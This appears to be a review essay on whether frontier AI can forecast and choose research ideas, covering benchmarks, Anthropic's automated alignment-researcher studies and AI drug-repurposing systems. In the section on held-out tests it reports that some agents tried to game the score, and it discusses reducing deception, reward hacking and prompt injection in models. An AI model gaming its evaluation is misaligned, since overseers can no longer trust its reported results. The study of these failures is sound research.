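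In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about discoveries instead of individual experiments. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Six models had to say whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, and none scored above 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%, but the models' scores are corrected for a tendency to favour one answer, so 50% is probably the fairer comparison. The models did much better at picking, from a list of options, the approach that would make an advance possible. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

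The yes-or-no questions are a poor measure of how well a model can choose ideas. Whether an advance appears by a given month depends partly on who is working on it and when they publish. For example, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered a question about a new kind of opioid drug because it rated such a specific finding as unlikely to appear by the deadline. The models also did barely better on events from before their training data ended, which may have been covered in that data. This suggests that the wording or narrowness of the questions was part of the difficulty. Choosing among approaches is closer to what a laboratory has to decide, and the models did well at it.

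### Why some judges succeed

Four of these tests put people and AI on the same questions.

| What the judge predicts | Best AI score | People's score | Score from guessing | AI trained on past answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI methods scored higher | 64.4% | 48.9% | 50% | Yes |
| Tier of journal that published a management study | 59.2% | 41.6% | 25% | Yes |
| Which of two AI safety proposals a researcher preferred | 60% | 77% | 50% | No |
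| Result of an experiment in natural science | 26% | About 20% | Varies | No |

Whether a model was trained on thousands of earlier answers explains the results in the table better than whether the answer key is a measured outcome or a human preference. AI beat people by a wide margin on one test of each kind. Without such training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance on pairs of AI methods, and the leading models were only slightly above chance on management studies. The judge that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings also did much better than untrained judges.

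Fields that can check their ideas easily still have an advantage, because checking produces the training data. A single AI paper may compare ten methods on five benchmarks, and thousands of papers use similar benchmarks. Biology has nothing equivalent for most questions, since each experiment has its own set-up and measurements. AI safety has few settled outcomes, and TASTE has only 92 pairs. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, some models improved and others did not.

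The value of a high score also depends on what counts as the right answer. A model may learn which ideas work if it is trained on measured outcomes, but training it on people's preferences will also teach it their mistakes.

A date cut-off does not remove every form of leakage. In all the tests built from papers, somebody wrote the description of the idea after learning the result. Authors may describe a successful method in more detail, and Wen and colleagues' system slightly favoured longer descriptions. Even the 33 unpublished pairs came from reports that participants wrote after finishing their experiments. The cleanest test is to write down both the idea and the prediction before anyone runs the experiment.

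### Results from late 2026

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, came close to that design. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs from past data-science competitions and then carried them out. Five models predicted each new score from only the existing program, its score and the proposed change. For Claude Opus 5.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in score was 0.70, and it was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or harm. The weakest of the five, Kimi K3, had a correlation of 0.36.

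None of these models had special training for the task, so the strongest recent models can evidently judge some ideas without it. The conditions were favourable, though. The researchers had asked for half the changes to make the program worse, so the results varied more and good changes were easier to separate from bad ones. The models also relied partly on seeing the code, which does not exist when a laboratory chooses among proposals. No people made predictions, so the study does not show whether the models were better than an experienced engineer.

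Models still predict much better when they are given records of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave Claude Opus 5 the results of past experiments from the same research project and asked it to rank new ones by expected improvement. The records raised the average correlation between its ranking and the true one from 0.51 to 0.77 across five projects. In a comparison of 13 models on one project, the weakest model with the records did better than the strongest without them. Records from other projects also helped, but less. A laboratory may therefore gain more from good notes on its failures than from switching to a better model.

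*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest human baseline. It measures two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A model or a person proposes experiments on an assigned problem, a separate AI agent writes the code and reports back, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each of eight problems in AI development. The best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

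The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. Forecasters use estimates like this to predict how fast AI will improve.

This is good evidence that an AI can now choose experiments better than experts when the problem is fixed and feedback is quick. The human experts could not use AI to help design their experiments, so the study does not show how well they would have done with it. To guard against chance results, the best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

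Clear feedback seems to have helped the models. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts were not tested on the harder version. But the harder version is closer to most research, where nobody supplies a reliable score after each attempt.

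## AI and human ideas tested against the same alignment benchmarks

Some research problems provide a reliable score after each attempt, including a few in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic used such problems in two studies in 2026. In each, Claude agents proposed, tested and revised ways to train a model, and the researchers compared the best results with those of human methods on the same benchmarks. The second study is the most direct report so far of AI ideas beating new human proposals on a measured outcome. But unlike the people who wrote the proposals, the agents could revise their ideas after seeing scores.

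### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. (Wen also led the study that asked a judge to choose between pairs of AI methods.)

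The weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters, judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The strong model, with 4 billion, had to learn the same skill from those judgments, including the wrong ones. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's result when trained on correct answers − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75% with only the weak teacher's help scores 0.75.

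For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was 0.23. Because these methods already existed, the study does not show how the agents' ideas compare with new human ones.

The agents started with the researchers' code for those methods. Each received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight the training gives to different examples. They shared findings and code with one another. After five more days, or 800 hours of work in total, their best method reached 0.97. One of their stranger methods scored 0.75. It kept only half of the training examples, favouring those where the teacher's label fitted the way the strong model grouped similar examples.

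The agents' work cost about $18,000, including computing. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 before computing, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study. The two sides may have had similar budgets, but the agents' budget covered about seven times as many hours.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could request unlimited scores on the test examples. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test into practice material. Results on other kinds of data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

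The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical report identifies this method as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. The method relied on the production model's own preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes, and the researchers tried only one simple way of measuring them. Because this was a single attempt that did not use the best method, it is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work at full scale, but the study also provides no evidence that they can.

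### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used new human proposals as its baseline. Chen (not the Chen who studied student teams), Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, in which a model under pressure states something it otherwise identifies as false, and sycophancy, in which it drops a correct answer to agree with the user.

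Four agents first surveyed the literature on the failure. Five other agents then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, ranked a few possible methods and wrote a short paper on its first choice before testing it. An AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores, shared them with the other agents and started again. Teams typically tested 150 to 220 methods per failure. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

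The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore scores 43%, and a method that closes none of the gap on any one benchmark scores zero overall.

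The agents' best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the safety gap. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing what the user wants.

A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company might not accept that decline in a product.

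### The human proposals

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with at least one year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal before Chen and colleagues accepted it. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

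This is a stronger baseline than the one in the Stanford trial, where people spent 5.5 hours on average and the topics were broader. But the participants may not represent the best alignment researchers, and Chen and colleagues note that people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The human scores below measure only safety. Ideas that failed the check on general abilities, including the only human idea for power seeking, officially scored zero.

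| Alignment failure | Number of human ideas | Gap closed by best human idea | Gap closed by agents' best method | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
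| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

(Jailbreaks are disguised harmful requests that a model should refuse, and prompt injection hides instructions in the documents or tool results that a model reads.)

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9) to outscore the best human idea. This includes two failures where every human idea scored zero, so any success would beat them. On the four failures where at least one human idea passed the general check and scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours. Excluding the computing needed for the experiments, running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $128 in model use, which is less than one of the researchers earns in an hour.

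Anthropic's blog post on the study makes a more dramatic comparison, in which six researchers closed 20% of the deception gap and agents closed 85%. The six were those among the study's 28 participants who proposed ideas for deception. The 20% is the average of their six ideas, while the 85% is the average of the best methods from several agent runs, each chosen from many attempts.

Comparing a typical human idea with a selected AI idea exaggerates the difference. On the deception benchmark, the best human idea closed 68% of the gap and the agents' best method in the main run closed 82%. That is a lead of 14 points, compared with 65 over the typical human idea. A laboratory that could test all six human ideas would have found the one that closed 68%. The second-highest human score marked on the researchers' chart is 51%, so if the other four ideas scored about zero, the human average would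 be 20%.

### Better ideas or more feedback

The human results depended almost entirely on the quality of the first ideas, while the agents could also learn from testing theirs. At an even pace, a team of agents testing 150 methods in 48 hours would have tried about 20 by the time it passed the best human idea. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also say that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' figure.

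The scoring rule put untested ideas at a disadvantage. A sound idea would score zero if it failed to improve one benchmark, perhaps because the training was slightly too weak. The person who proposed the best human idea for deception warned that too small a change would score zero "just like a broken one", and described the numerical settings as starting values to tune. An agent, by contrast, could adjust the settings and try again if its method narrowly failed, and could weaken a method until it passed the check on general abilities.

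The time the agents took to pass the human ideas suggests that testing contributed a great deal to their results. If their first ideas had been much better than the human ones, they should have taken the lead almost immediately, but they did so only on reward hacking, where all five human ideas had scored zero. On jailbreaks, they needed 14.5 hours to pass a human idea that had closed just 10% of the gap. This does not show that their first ideas were worse than typical human ones, because they had to beat the best of as many as seven proposals.

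The two best ideas for deception have the same core, which makes the contribution of testing easier to see. Both train the model on its own honest answers so that it responds under pressure as it would without pressure. The human proposal concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in. The agents' method added pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one with a true statement and one with a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. Much of the agents' 14-point lead could come from refinements like this, though chance and selection may also have contributed.

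The agents' ideas were not more original either. Three AI models rated the ideas from 1 to 100 for how far they were from earlier work and how surprising they were. Human ideas averaged 45 for distance and 42 for surprise, compared with 42 and 36 for the agents' winning methods and 37 and 33 for a random sample of the agents' ideas. The gaps are small, but AI judges in other studies favoured AI work, and that bias would not explain a human lead. The agents mostly improved on methods already common in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

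Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made better starting points. They ran 30 new teams, each starting from a different human idea, and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. They told the first group to implement the human idea faithfully, improve it and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea did not help either. Those teams' methods were more varied at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

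Anthropic suggests that current agents may therefore not need direction from experienced researchers. The result is equally good evidence that the agents' own starting ideas were no better than the human ones. If the agents' ideas had been much better, teams that started with human ideas should have finished behind, unless they soon switched to other ideas. The simplest explanation is that the starting point hardly matters after many rounds of testing. Even the teams that weren't given a human idea began by reading human research, so the experiment does not show that agents could do without human ideas altogether.

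The April study seems to contradict this, since agents with different starting directions progressed faster and finished with a higher score. Agents without them soon settled on a few similar approaches, although they still scored nearly three times the human baseline. But the study had only one team of nine agents in each condition, so chance could explain part of the difference. The starting directions were also broad, whereas the August teams received complete proposals.

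While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse than letting agents develop ideas as they went. Many of the pooled ideas were similar, and many that sounded well founded failed in practice. Agents that could see early results dropped weak ideas sooner. The researchers did not repeat this comparison at full scale, but the result fits the other evidence that feedback mattered more than the quality of the first ideas.

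Agents that receive feedback still have to work out why a method failed and propose a better one, so their success is not a matter of luck. Each revision is a new hypothesis. The studies show that agents do this well when they get a score within hours, but provide much less evidence that an agent could beat an experienced researcher with a single untested proposal. That would require good judgment about untested ideas, and in *TASTE* even the best model often disagreed with safety researchers about proposals.

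A fairer experiment would have two stages. In the first, people and agents would each submit one idea, and the researchers would score these initial ideas without revision. Both sides would then have the same budget to test and improve their ideas, which would measure how well each side learns from results. People might gain a lot in the second stage, because many of their proposals scored zero for reasons that a few tests could have revealed.

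### Held-out tests and larger models

A method can raise its score by exploiting peculiarities of the benchmarks instead of fixing the behaviour, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. In both studies, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

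Having several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second. On a third, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%.

The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour in another over a conversation. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The agents' methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure. But for the two failures where the researchers audited methods from across the ranking, the top method was little better than a middling one:

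| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For deception, the difference between the last two columns is within the margin of error. The agents' 14-point lead on deception was measured only on the benchmarks they were trying to improve, because the held-out tests and audits compared their methods with untrained models, not with the human ideas. If gains near the top of the ranking add little to safety in new situations, the best human idea might do as well as the agents' method in an audit. The agents' advantage is much more likely to be real on failures where every human idea scored zero.

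Another test was closer to production than the April test. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

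This is better evidence than the April trial that agents' methods can work on a large commercial model, but the agents' result is not equivalent to that of Anthropic's full training, which had many other aims. The agents were improving their scores on the same kind of audit that produced the final figure, and that audit covered only ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. This part of the study had no human proposals, so it does not show whether people would have done better.

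### Easy gains and diminishing returns

In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer and a co-author argue that agents may find many easy improvements without speeding up research much, because research taste is still the bottleneck. They rely partly on *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, in which Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than people but, unlike them, can't reach the top of the tree.

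In the model, people and agents search for improvements that nobody has found yet. The share still to find is:

remaining = λ × e^(−a − h) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, and a and h are how much agents and humans search. Each amount is the money spent multiplied by how fast that money finds improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find.

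Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can find 60 of them. One unit of money buys 2 units of searching by agents or 0.5 by people. With one unit of money, agents would find 52 improvements and people 39. With two units, agents would find 59 and people 63. Doubling the spending on agents adds only seven improvements because agents can't find most of the remaining ones. The model therefore predicts that agents will lead at first and people will overtake them later. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of AI models to produce a jump in progress, followed by another slowdown.

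The August results fit the prediction of sharply diminishing returns. On average, the ten teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of their run. In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week improving ten behaviours at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions were no better.

But the easy gains can be most of what is available, as in the April study, where the agents recovered 97% of the gap. Diminishing returns on one problem also matter less if agents can move on to another. In August, they made progress on ten failures, spending no more than two days on each. Easy improvements on many problems could be worth a great deal even if agents never find the hardest improvements.

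A plateau may also reflect the task rather than the agents' limits. In another week-long experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests, which the rules did not allow. The winning method scored 21.6%.

The plateau can also rise. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising, the best score for sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, but this was a single run, and the new method did worse than the original one in Petri audits. On power seeking, the same rule left the score unchanged at 41% but produced a much safer model in the audits. Asking for less obvious ideas may therefore help agents find improvements they would otherwise miss, but not reliably.

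The apple-picking model also predicts that agents will get further if people have already found some of the difficult improvements. Starting from human ideas did not help the August teams get further. This is only weak evidence against the model, because untested proposals written in eight hours are very different from a method that people have spent months improving.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested agents on a problem that people had already worked on much more. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It gave agents the March 2026 record and looked for the budget at which people would start to achieve more than agents for the same money. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it estimated this budget at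 between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain because it relies mainly on interviews with two contributors.

METR's test included Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents. It found real improvements, but they were small compared with what people had already achieved. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR re-tested their final programs. The two studies' results differ at least partly because their human baselines did. The August participants had no feedback, while the contestants had been testing and building on one another's work for almost two years.

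Cunningham and Shetty's model implies that a laboratory should pay for agents first and switch to people once further agent work brings less improvement per dollar. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them. Neither August experiment with human ideas tested this order, because people supplied the ideas at the start. To test it, a laboratory could give experienced researchers the agents' best methods, the same benchmarks and a few days of computing, and see whether they can still find improvements after the agents have stopped making progress.

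## Drug hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin tested in the laboratory

In the August alignment study, agents trained each model for about half an hour before receiving its scores. Biological experiments are much slower. To test a drug on miniature livers, researchers may have to grow the tissue for almost two weeks, add the drug, then wait several more days for a result. Laboratory tests of AI hypotheses in medicine therefore tend to cover a handful of ideas instead of hundreds.

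On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose hypotheses of this kind. Google DeepMind built Co-Scientist, and FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin. Both first appeared in 2025 preprints and run on models from around that time.

Much of the testing concerned drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits language models because the clues are often published years before anyone connects them. For example, researchers understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, but took another ten years to discover that it also protects hearing through the same mechanism.

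### How Co-Scientist develops a hypothesis

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language and can comment on its ideas as it works. Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, describes five kinds of agent, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model:

1. The generation agent searches the literature and stages debates to produce initial ideas.
2. The reflection agent reviews the ideas for quality, novelty and plausibility.
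3. The ranking agent runs a tournament between them.
4. The evolution agent combines or reworks the ideas that did best.
5. The meta-review agent summarises the feedback so that the other agents can do better in the next round.

The tournament ranks ideas with chess-style Elo ratings. An idea gains points by winning a comparison with another idea, and gains more if its opponent had a high rating. An AI judge picks the winners, so an idea can reach the top without any new evidence that it is true. In Google's automated evaluations, hypotheses scored higher when the system spent more computing time on them, but those scores can also rise without new evidence.

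### Leukaemia drugs in cell lines

Co-Scientist proposed single drugs and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers, reports that the treatments showed potential benefits in cell lines (cells that keep multiplying in a dish). Some of the drugs inhibited the cancer cells at concentrations that doctors could use in patients.

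These dish tests are an early stage because they cannot show how the liver would break the drug down or whether the drug would damage healthy organs. The researchers say that the treatments need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. The press release does not give the number of candidates that failed or compare the drugs with ones that cancer specialists chose. It therefore supports the claim that Co-Scientist can suggest drugs worth testing further, but not the claim that it suggests better drugs than people do.

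### Liver fibrosis: AI and human targets in the same test

The liver study did include a human baseline. Liver fibrosis is scarring caused by long-term injury, and few treatments exist. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested drugs on organoids, which are small clusters of human cells that resemble an organ. They grew the organoids from stem cells and added a protein called TGFβ to make them scar. They had engineered the collagen-producing cells to glow, which let them track the scarring under a microscope.

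Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor who led the work, told Dolan that the results came from a single prompt. The prompt specified the organoids and the area of interest, epigenomics, which is the study of chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist proposed three targets, meaning proteins for a drug to block. For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two others. The team tested the five targets with seven drugs.

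| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Drugs that reduced scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 | 1 |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | 3 |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | 0 |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | 0 |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | 0 |

Drugs aimed at two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs aimed at the human's two targets did not. The four effective drugs worked at doses that were not toxic to the cells, whereas the DNMT1 drug was toxic and ineffective.

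This is the closest thing to a head-to-head laboratory test of AI and human drug hypotheses among the cases covered here, but it is far too small to show which source is better. Both of the targets that worked were among the AI's three out of five, which would happen by chance 30% of the time. Four of the AI's five drugs worked and neither of the two human-chosen drugs did, which would happen by chance 14% of the time if the drugs were independent. However, the drugs are not independent, because three of the four successful ones block the same protein.

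Guan and colleagues analysed images of 16,333 organoids across all the treatments in the study, so there is little reason to doubt that the drugs worked in this system. But measuring more organoids does not increase the number of hypotheses tested. If AI targets worked two-thirds of the time and human targets one-third of the time, a study would need more than 30 targets from each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

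The human baseline was also just two targets chosen by one person, Peltz. Guan and colleagues describe them as "two other epigenomic targets", so he apparently could not choose HDAC or BRD4, which the AI had proposed, even if he thought they were promising. A fairer design would have had several liver specialists write down their targets before seeing the AI's list, and would have counted any target named by both sides for both.

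Peltz's choices were reasonable, since drugs that block EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models and SMARCA2/4 interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers. The EZH2 drug may have failed in organoids because the mouse results do not carry over to people, or because the organoids lack something the drug needs to work. Each of his targets was also tested with only one drug, while BRD4 was tested with three. All three BRD4 drugs worked, so any one of them would have given the same result, but a second drug might have worked for one of Peltz's targets.

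Human researchers had already found drugs that reduce scarring in these organoids by other means. The study included three that the group had previously identified, and all three worked again. The success of one is unsurprising because it blocks the receptor for TGFβ, the protein that causes the scarring in this test. Neither of Peltz's two new targets succeeded, but that result alone understates what human researchers had achieved on the problem.

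The AI's best-known suggestion, the HDAC drug vorinostat, was not entirely new either. It is an approved cancer treatment. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in PubMed, a medical database. Seven mentioned vorinostat, and only two had directly investigated it as a treatment. Co-Scientist had therefore found a lead that the field had largely neglected, which is useful to a laboratory even though someone else had thought of it first. Peltz, who was writing a grant application in the same area, said the suggestion surprised him.

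The organoid results are still a long way from a treatment. The researchers added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but patients usually seek treatment for scars they already have. In November 2025, Peltz said that his group was testing whether vorinostat reduces established fibrosis and was talking to drug companies and other organisations about trying the drug as a treatment.

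### Robin's two rounds of experiments

Robin automates more of the research cycle. It proposes drugs, analyses the experimental results and uses them to make new proposals. Ghareeb and colleagues applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin starts with only the name of a disease. One agent, Crow, writes short literature reviews, and another, Falcon, writes longer ones. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin listed ten processes that might cause the disease, each with a way to study it in cells. An AI judge compared the ten in pairs, and the winner concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells normally engulf and digest waste from the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, and they do it less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

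It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the judge ran another tournament. With 30 candidates there are 435 possible pairs, of which Robin compared 300 at random. It turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength, s:

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A candidate with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses, so it can rank the candidates without comparing every pair.

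Ghareeb and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions using experts' choices between pairs of candidates. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would produce. When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. The researchers tested only the drugs at the top of the first list, so the experiments could not show whether the judge's preferences, which were roughly the same as the experts', pick out drugs that work.

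The researchers tested the top five candidates on a line of human retinal cells. They treated the cells with a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, processed the measurements. The team pursued Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK.

Robin next suggested measuring how the drug changed gene activity. The activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells remove fats, had tripled. Ghareeb and colleagues consider *ABCA1* a possible new drug target, though they say it is unclear whether the change is specific to Y-27632 or would result from anything that increases phagocytosis.

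Robin then proposed a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human scientist who analysed the data got 1.75-fold. Both figures mean that the drug worked. *Put the lab in the loop*, a later summary of the research, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, close to the human one.

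Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 is doubtful as well. The researchers tested each drug at the highest concentration they found suggested in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. This fivefold difference could easily explain why ripasudil did better. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need tests at several doses, yet they take ripasudil's result as a sign that Robin can improve its hypotheses through feedback. Since both drugs block the same enzyme, the second round looks more like a sensible follow-up to the first than an independent success.

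The hit rate is hard to work out because the two rounds add up to 15 candidates, but the preprint's list of drug concentrations includes five compounds that those rounds do not account for. The *Nature* version also highlights a third compound, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. According to Ghareeb (2026), a notice also titled *Robin*, nobody had previously proposed this way of increasing phagocytosis, to the team's knowledge. Three notable compounds out of 15 or 20 would be a respectable result, but the preprint describes no tests of drugs chosen by eye specialists or at random for comparison. If many drugs increase phagocytosis in these cells, other lists might have done as well as Robin's.

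The team says that nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. But other researchers had suggested them for the wet form, and one paper that Robin read had shown that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in human retinal cells. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse's researchers replied that it would have been very hard to reach without their agents, but accepted that it was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both systems' hypotheses as largely straightforward claims that a given drug will work for a given disease.

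The history of dabrafenib suggests that an idea can be obvious in retrospect and still valuable. The more serious doubt is whether ripasudil helps patients. The researchers used beads in place of the retinal waste Robin had suggested because beads were easier to obtain, and a few hours in a dish is a poor imitation of a disease that develops over years. The *Nature* version adds tests on cells taken from human retinas, which is an improvement on a cell line, but *Put the lab in the loop* notes that the researchers did not test the drugs on people with the disease. The wording also became more cautious, from "a novel treatment" in the preprint's abstract to "promising therapeutic candidates" in the *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) quotes.

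### An unpublished discovery about bacteria

Co-Scientist's most famous result did not involve a new experiment. A team at Imperial College London had been studying cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that contains its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Most phages can infect only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After years of experiments, the team found that this happens because cf-PICIs make their own heads, leave the cell without tails, and then pick up tails from phages that infect other species.

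Before publishing this, the researchers asked Co-Scientist how identical cf-PICIs spread between species, giving it only public information. The answer took about two days, according to 张 (2026) in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The first of Co-Scientist's five ranked hypotheses was that the heads can attach to tails from a wide range of phages. Dolan reports that other leading AI models did not produce this answer.

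This can reasonably be called a match with human work, because the team had not published its conclusion and the model could not have recalled it from a paper. The correct hypothesis was also first on the model's list, so a laboratory able to run only one test would have chosen the right one.

The main objection is that earlier papers contained much of the answer. In 2023, the same group published a paper reporting that these elements steal phage tails to spread, though the researchers then thought that cf-PICIs took tails only from phages in the same cell. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received this paper. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

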